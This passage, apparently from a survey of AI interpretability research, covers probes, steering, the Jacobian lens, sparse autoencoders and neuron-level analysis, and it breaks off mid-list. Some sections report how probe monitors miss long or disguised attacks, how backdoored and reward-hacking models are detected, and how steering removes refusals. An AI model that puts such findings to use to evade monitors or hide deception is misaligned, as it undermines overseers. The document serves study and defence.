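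Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal or medical records, where a short list of rules can be about as accurate as a complex model. The case is weaker for images and text. Rules about pixels would explain nothing, because a single pixel means very little, and no short list of rules is enough to generate an essay.

Some researchers therefore build part of the explanation into a neural network. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes networks that learn groups of inputs and base their predictions on those groups. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier that highlights the regions relevant to its prediction. Randomising the weights greatly changed the highlighted regions. Such designs reduce the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model's computation, but a person still learns only which region mattered. For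 language models, Barez and colleagues cover training methods that make the weights, attention or internal features sparse, meaning mostly zero, leaving less for a person to trace.

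## Reading and steering concepts in a model's activations

A heat map can show which part of an image a classifier relied on, but not which concept it detected there. Researchers can look for concepts in the activations instead. Many of their methods depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. An activation vector h is then roughly a sum,

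h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where each v is the direction for one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the current input.

The success of many simple linear methods supports the hypothesis, but there are counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction measures which day it is. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

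### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for the direction of one chosen concept. To detect requests about hacking, for example, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect requests and label each one 1 if it is about hacking and 0 if it is not.
2. Run the model on each request and record the residual stream h at one layer, for instance at the last token.
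3. Fit a direction w and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to the labels. This is logistic regression, and the model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the probe on new requests, preferably from a different source.

The last step is essential because h may contain 4,000 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers can also train probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features.

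An early form of this idea is TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and fits a linear classifier to separate their activations. This gives a direction called the concept activation vector. For each photograph in a set of zebra photographs, the user then calculates whether moving its activations slightly in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. If it would for 90 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. Repeating the test with random pictures in place of the stripes shows how high a score can be by chance.

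### Present but perhaps unused

High probe accuracy shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses that information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for parts of speech could do well by detecting how common a word is. Unlike an ordinary probe, TCAV measures how the output responds to a change in the activations, though only a very small one.

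Control tasks test whether a probe's accuracy depends too heavily on the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. This second probe can succeed only by memorising words, so they subtracted its accuracy from that of the real probe and called the difference selectivity. If the real probe scores 97% and the control 90%, the selectivity is only 7 points. In ELMo, an early language model, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second. Accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the first layer, where memorisation may explain more of the result.

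Concept removal tests whether the model needs the information. The researcher deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Other directions may still carry the concept, so researchers often train a new probe on what remains and repeat the deletion. Elazar and colleagues applied this test to the language model BERT in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's predictions.

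Removing a concept can give misleading results. If behaviour stays the same, the model may have a redundant copy of the information. If behaviour gets worse, the deletion may have damaged other concepts, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Steering with a difference of means

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of deleting one. The usual recipe takes the average activation over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the opposite:

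v = mean(h | wanted) − mean(h | unwanted), h̃ = h + αv.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 1) on requests the model refuses and (1, 1) on requests it answers. Then v, the difference between the averages, is (3, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 adds half of v, which moves an activation of (1, 2) to (2.5, 2), closer to the average for refused requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests by adding such a direction, and answer harmful ones by removing it.

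A successful intervention is better evidence than probe accuracy that a direction affects behaviour. It still doesn't identify the mechanism, because the added vector can change several features or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A direction found on one task may also fail on another.

Steering is a relatively weak way to control a model's answers. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested how well different methods could make two Gemma-2 models include a chosen concept in their answers while still following the instruction and writing fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Steering with difference-of-means vectors did much worse, although these vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts. A prompt is thus a better first choice for a developer who only wants to change a model's answers. Steering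 is more useful for testing what a direction does, or for suppressing a representation that could distort an experiment, such as a model's awareness of being tested.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled examples for every concept, so it can miss concepts that nobody thought to label. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead scores every token in a model's vocabulary without labels. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

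The method starts from the effect of a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer at position t and every later position t′. The slopes that describe this effect form a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over both sets of positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

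To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual final steps, which are normalisation and a table W_U that turns the result into a score for each token. The reading consists of the highest-scoring tokens.

Averaging over many prompts separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the activation for "spider" may raise the probability of "eight". Such effects should largely cancel in the average, while the tendency to mention spiders remains. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the final steps directly, which works poorly in early layers because those layers represent concepts differently. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer by predicting the model's output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

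Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the concepts they read there affect the model's answers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens direction for its chosen item with the direction for another item. In 88% of trials, the new item moved into the model's five most likely answers. They then took separate, broader vectors for the same concepts and split each into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, although it made up only 6% to 7% of the vectors' variance, while swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%.

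A removal experiment gave similar evidence. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a dishonesty score of 0.25 out of 1 when it reported on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Training it to write ethical reflections when asked lowered the score to 0.07, even though the test included no request for one. Deleting the lens directions for 176 ethics-related tokens raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the same deletion left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second benchmark, deletion reversed only part of the improvement from training and made the original model more deceptive.

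### What can corrupt the reading

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "photo" could mean a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. The output is also a ranked list of tokens, so it doesn't show how the concepts relate. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next word the model will write.

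Other errors come from the average itself. Slopes describe small changes, but real activations can differ by large amounts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses how non-linearity across these larger differences biases the reading. Some positions also have very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and calculates a Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings.

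Errors also build up as the calculation passes back through many layers, and readings from roughly the first third of a model are mostly unintelligible. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some quantities, such as the normalisation factor, as constants when calculating slopes. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, on a prompt requesting the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. The R-lens did not help with the smallest models tested.

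How well the J-lens works may also depend on model size. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results on GPT-2, a small, older model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports a successful replication on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. The reviewer considers the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less reliable for confirming them, and expects false positives.

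### Probes as misuse monitors

Probes can serve as safety monitors that need little compute. Anthropic's filter for Claude uses one to screen conversations for a larger classifier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could do serious harm. On real conversations from other sources, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The developer still has to decide in advance which concepts to monitor.

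Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But several probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, in which the harmful request appeared alongside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

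| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
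| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The first failure comes from averaging scores across all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores +5 and every other token scores −1. The average is +2 in a 200-token prompt but almost −1 in a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest score avoids this dilution, but then any one of the 900,000 tokens in a long harmless prompt could set off a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

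None of these designs solved the problem of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. The design that missed only 3.9% of them raised far too many false alarms to be usable. Running a probe first and sending only its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

Probes can do better with more training data and a memory of earlier tokens. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents used tools. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model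 Kimi K3. The comparison is biased towards the probe because a language-model procedure had labelled both the training and the test data. The probe could learn that procedure's standards, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy.

On isolated requests, the language models raised fewer false alarms than the probe. At the strictest setting, Kimi K3 flagged 0.13% of harmless security questions and the probe flagged 2.0%, but the probe caught more of the harmful ones (67.6%, compared with 57.6% for Kimi K3).

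With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output speed by 4.8% when it shared the model's graphics processors and by 0.6% when it ran on a separate one. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so these were not adaptive attacks.

### Detecting deception without labels

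An expert can usually judge from the text whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes. A model could give a user the same wrong drug dose, in the same words, because it lacks the right information, because it is playing a character, or because it represents the right dose internally and states another to mislead the user.

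Researchers therefore create cases where they think they know the answer. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe, a model had a backdoor that made it misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used this difference as a direction. It identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. However, the triggered and ordinary activations were so far apart that many other directions would probably have worked too. The result may therefore not carry over to deception that nobody planted.

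In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests such as one where the model conceals insider trading, but they judged it insufficient as a robust defence. When researchers instruct a model to lie, a probe can learn to detect the instruction or the role-play instead of the lie.

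The same difficulty applies to the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues used it on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and found words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens's readings on ordinary coding requests. Readings from a normal model contained essentially none. But the words had already appeared after the model was fine-tuned on documents about cheating, before it had practised any cheating, so they could reflect the topic of its training as well as an intention to deceive.

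Reading a model's beliefs directly from its activations still leaves the problem of checking whether the reading is correct. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the J-lens to look for words related to falsity while models repeated false statements. The lens found many such words in the original model. In a model conditioned by its prompt to accept a false statement, it found about as few as when that model repeated a true one. The conditioned model may have believed the statement, or it may have represented its doubt in a form the lens misses, and there is no independent record of its beliefs to check against.

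Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing detectors on behaviour they can verify. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* used a model that sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it, which gave each case a known label. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 on new cases, compared with 0.690 for one that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

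A detector that passes such tests may still fail later, because developers or attackers can train models so that probes miss what they should detect. Alfano and colleagues leave open how their probe would perform against a model that tried to evade it.

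## Sparse autoencoders and neurons as units of explanation

Researchers want to divide a network's activations into parts and work out what each part means, so that they can find faults nobody thought to probe for. Neurons are the obvious parts to use because a network already computes one number for each. But much of the field abandoned single neurons for sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of parts. In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to understand than people had thought.

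### Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to seemingly unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects other early evidence. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, which suggested that neurons were not special units. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average.

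In 2023, Anthropic researchers graded how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the grader could form no hypothesis about it.

### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis offers a cause. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

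v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation h is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero.

| Features present | Activation h | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
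| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is present, half as strong as they should be when two are present, and useless when all three are present. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, the figure is 57%.

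Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first activates positively for feature 1 and negatively for features 2 and 3, so it has no simple label. Larger layers have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

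However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles and don't interfere, yet each of the two neurons responds to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the problem, a researcher needs to recover the separate features from their overlapping sum. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into M feature strengths, where M is usually much larger than the number of entries in h, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

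f = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Here Wₑ, W_d, bₑ and b_d are weights that training sets. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature strengths to zero. Researchers usually hold each column of W_d at length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, and others keep only the k strongest.

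The features come without names. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual way to label and score them:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is strong, passages from across the rest of its range, and some in which it is zero.
2. Ask a language model to describe what makes the feature active.
3. Give the model this description and new passages, and have it estimate how active the feature is in each.
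4. Compare the ranking of the estimates with the ranking of the true values. The correlation is the feature's score.

An average of these scores can be misleading. An autoencoder would have an excellent average if 100,000 of its features each detected one rare pair of words, even if its other 4,000 features were unintelligible and accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore weight each feature by how often it is active, which matters because features active on more than a tenth of tokens often seem uninterpretable.

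### From one layer to Claude

The method's first prominent success on language was with the same one-layer model whose neurons had scored so badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers decomposed the model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. They wrote that the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be engineering rather than science.

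According to Barez and colleagues, researchers extracted features from models with billions of parameters in mid-2024. That year, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, many features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, and amplifying a feature changed Claude's answers. When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

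### Missing, split and unstable features

The autoencoder reconstructions by Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. In 2024, OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, and GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An audit that relied on such features could miss whatever the model computes with the unexplained part of its activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss, which researchers had spent years lowering, may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is.

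Features also split as an autoencoder grows. A single feature for San Francisco in the smallest Claude autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is a problem because it means there is no natural point at which the list of features is complete.

The sparsity penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn features that the network does not have. In the two-neuron example, features 1 and 2 together produce the activation (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Rebuilding this activation from features 1 and 2 adds 2λ to the loss, while using a single extra feature for the pair adds only λ. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by learning the combination as its own feature, even though the network stores only the separate features.

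The pressure to activate few features can also keep a feature from activating where it should, a problem called feature absorption. Every mention of Paris is also a mention of a city, so an autoencoder can fold the "city" direction into its "Paris" feature and leave "city" at zero. Someone who monitors the "city" feature will then miss Paris. A monitor that relied on a feature for deception could similarly miss one particular kind of deception. Autoencoders can also contain features that never activate. In the largest Claude autoencoder, about 65% of features were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens.

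In 2025, Paulo and Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders find the same features each time they are trained. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, changing only the random starting weights. About 30% of the features matched. If the features were the network's own units, far more of them should have matched.

A stricter check is whether the method finds meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and other methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found activity related to human emotions. Some of a feature's apparent meaning may come from patterns in the text, which survive in the activations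 of an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

### A test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 on whether sparse autoencoders help detect requests with harmful intent, a practical safety task. They used an autoencoder on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They expected its features not to capture accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

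The detectors were trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals, so that a detector could not succeed just by spotting dangerous words.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

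This is one task on one model, and Smith and colleagues say it would not have changed their minds on its own. But other groups had found similar results for probing, unlearning and steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) matched the apparent benefits of autoencoders with simple baselines. The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

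### Finding what nobody labelled

A linear probe has an advantage in these comparisons because it learns from labels for exactly the concept being tested. An autoencoder learns without labels, so its defenders value it for discovery. In the DeepMind team's data, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. After finding this fault, the team corrected the data, which probably also made the linear probe look better than it would have otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults without an autoencoder, by reading the texts to which a linear probe gave its highest scores.

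Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better detectors, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right features. He thinks autoencoders are more promising for removing a known fault when no data can isolate it. In earlier work, he and colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features by hand, without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts that this suggests the task was easier than it looked.

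*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by DeepMind's interpretability team, calls sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery and cites features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. But the team thinks that once researchers know what they are looking for, they are better off building a dataset for it.

### What a neuron adds to the model

As autoencoders lost favour, other researchers went back to neurons with better tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons could be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

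In many current language models, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and g, u and w are fixed after training. SiLU works as a gate because it is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The activation a can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add w or −w. Researchers call these its two poles.

Most earlier work looked only at the inputs that activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at how a neuron affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active in seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raised the probability of "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did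 not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction into words the model is disposed to output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

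The 1% estimate concerns what neurons write, so it does not contradict the older finding that they respond to varied inputs. It may be too low, since the lens would miss a second concept that no single token expresses.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata claims more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous polysemantic neurons. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

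He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a lack of neurons caused superposition, the small versions should have mixed unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for each kind. This is the best evidence in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results.

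Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that grow in stages during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

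The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how weak an activation can be and still count. "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated until someone points out the link, but a resourceful person can find a link between many pairs of concepts. Observing the neuron at several points in training is a better test because it shows whether the link was really there.

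Goodfire's more quantitative follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it, though this figure covers only passages where the neuron was highly active.

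Random text is an easy comparison for testing a neuron's description. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of passages, and its description gives the right prediction for 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. Only about 16% of the passages predicted to activate the neuron would do so. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Objections to the neuron results

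The sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models. For each, it measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
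| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire had also left one expert, which processes every token, out of its pruning. With that expert's neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts.

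Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, even if each one is clear. Explaining a particular behaviour may require reading far fewer, as it did for subject-verb agreement. Ruling out every dangerous behaviour is a much larger task, and it appears to grow with the size of the model.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, sets these results against the original purpose of the research, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A description based on ordinary text can be accurate on ordinary text and wrong on a strange prompt. Adversarial examples are a reason to take this seriously, since attackers search for exactly the inputs on which a familiar pattern breaks down.

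Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons. She thinks superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. If she is right, neurons could be good units for explaining what each layer computes, while the residual stream would still be hard to decompose.

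### Neurons in use, and knowledge that unlearning hides

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Like autoencoder features, they are most attractive when there are no labelled examples, but unlike those features, they don't require training a second network.

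The study also examined unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Unlearning matters most for open-weight models, whose refusals attackers can easily remove. Developers usually judge its success by how far the model's score drops on questions about the dangerous subject. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of public models that had been through unlearning for cybersecurity with those of the original models.

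Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. For the methods that generalise, they compare the mechanism to a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Here the subject itself would be the trigger, so the model would answer cybersecurity questions badly while the facts remained in its weights. A low test score is therefore weak evidence of unlearning, because a model that still contains the facts can score as low as one that has lost them.

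Attacks on unlearned models support the same conclusion. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, note that adversarial prompts or a little further training can often restore the supposedly erased knowledge. They suspect this happens partly because existing methods neglect the embedding layer, and they propose a method that edits it as well. Such recovery attacks are a better test than a questionnaire, but like any attack, they can show only that knowledge remains, not that it has been erased.

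### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

If features overlap, an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. In the two-neuron example, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the strengths of the three features in the input. As long as the result is positive, the reading of feature 1 is

r₁ = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

An attacker who can change each strength by ε can lower this reading by ε + 0.5ε + 0.5ε = 2ε. Without overlap, the attacker could lower it by at most ε. The effect grows with the number of features. A thousand random directions in a space of 256 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.05 with any given direction, so well-chosen changes of ε to all of them could shift one reading by about 50ε more.

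In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy networks changed their robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarial training also reduced their measure of superposition in an 18-layer image classifier.

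The evidence from toy networks is strong because researchers know what the features are and can control how much they overlap, but the evidence from the image classifier is much weaker. Adversarial training changes many things about a network, including which patterns in the image it relies on, so something other than the drop in superposition could be making the network more robust.

Superposition cannot fully explain adversarial examples. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed has no hidden features to overlap, yet tiny changes fool it too. Interference also does not easily explain why the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on apparently mislabelled images did well on real photographs, a result that the fragile-features account predicts. Interference is a more natural explanation for the adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing.

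The neuron studies weaken the superposition account if their results carry over to networks under attack. A network whose neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts gives an attacker less interference between concepts to exploit, yet ordinary image classifiers remain easy to fool. But Tigges and colleagues found clear roles mainly for strong activations on ordinary text. The weak activations they could delete with little effect may matter much more under attack, because an attacker can push thousands of them in a harmful direction at once. Interference in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects it, would also remain.

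Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 would allow a more direct test. If superposition among neurons made the original network vulnerable, the version with a clean last layer should withstand PGD attacks noticeably better at the same attack budget and with similar clean accuracy. If it is just as easy to fool, the vulnerability must come mainly from something else.

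## Tracing circuits and checking the trace

To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to know which parts of the network affect which others, as well as what individual neurons or features represent. A circuit is a subset of parts and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits by changing activations and measuring how the output changes.

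### Copying one activation across

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from a run on a different prompt. A standard test case is the indirect-object task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The language model GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The experiment takes three runs:

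1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so that the right answer is "John".
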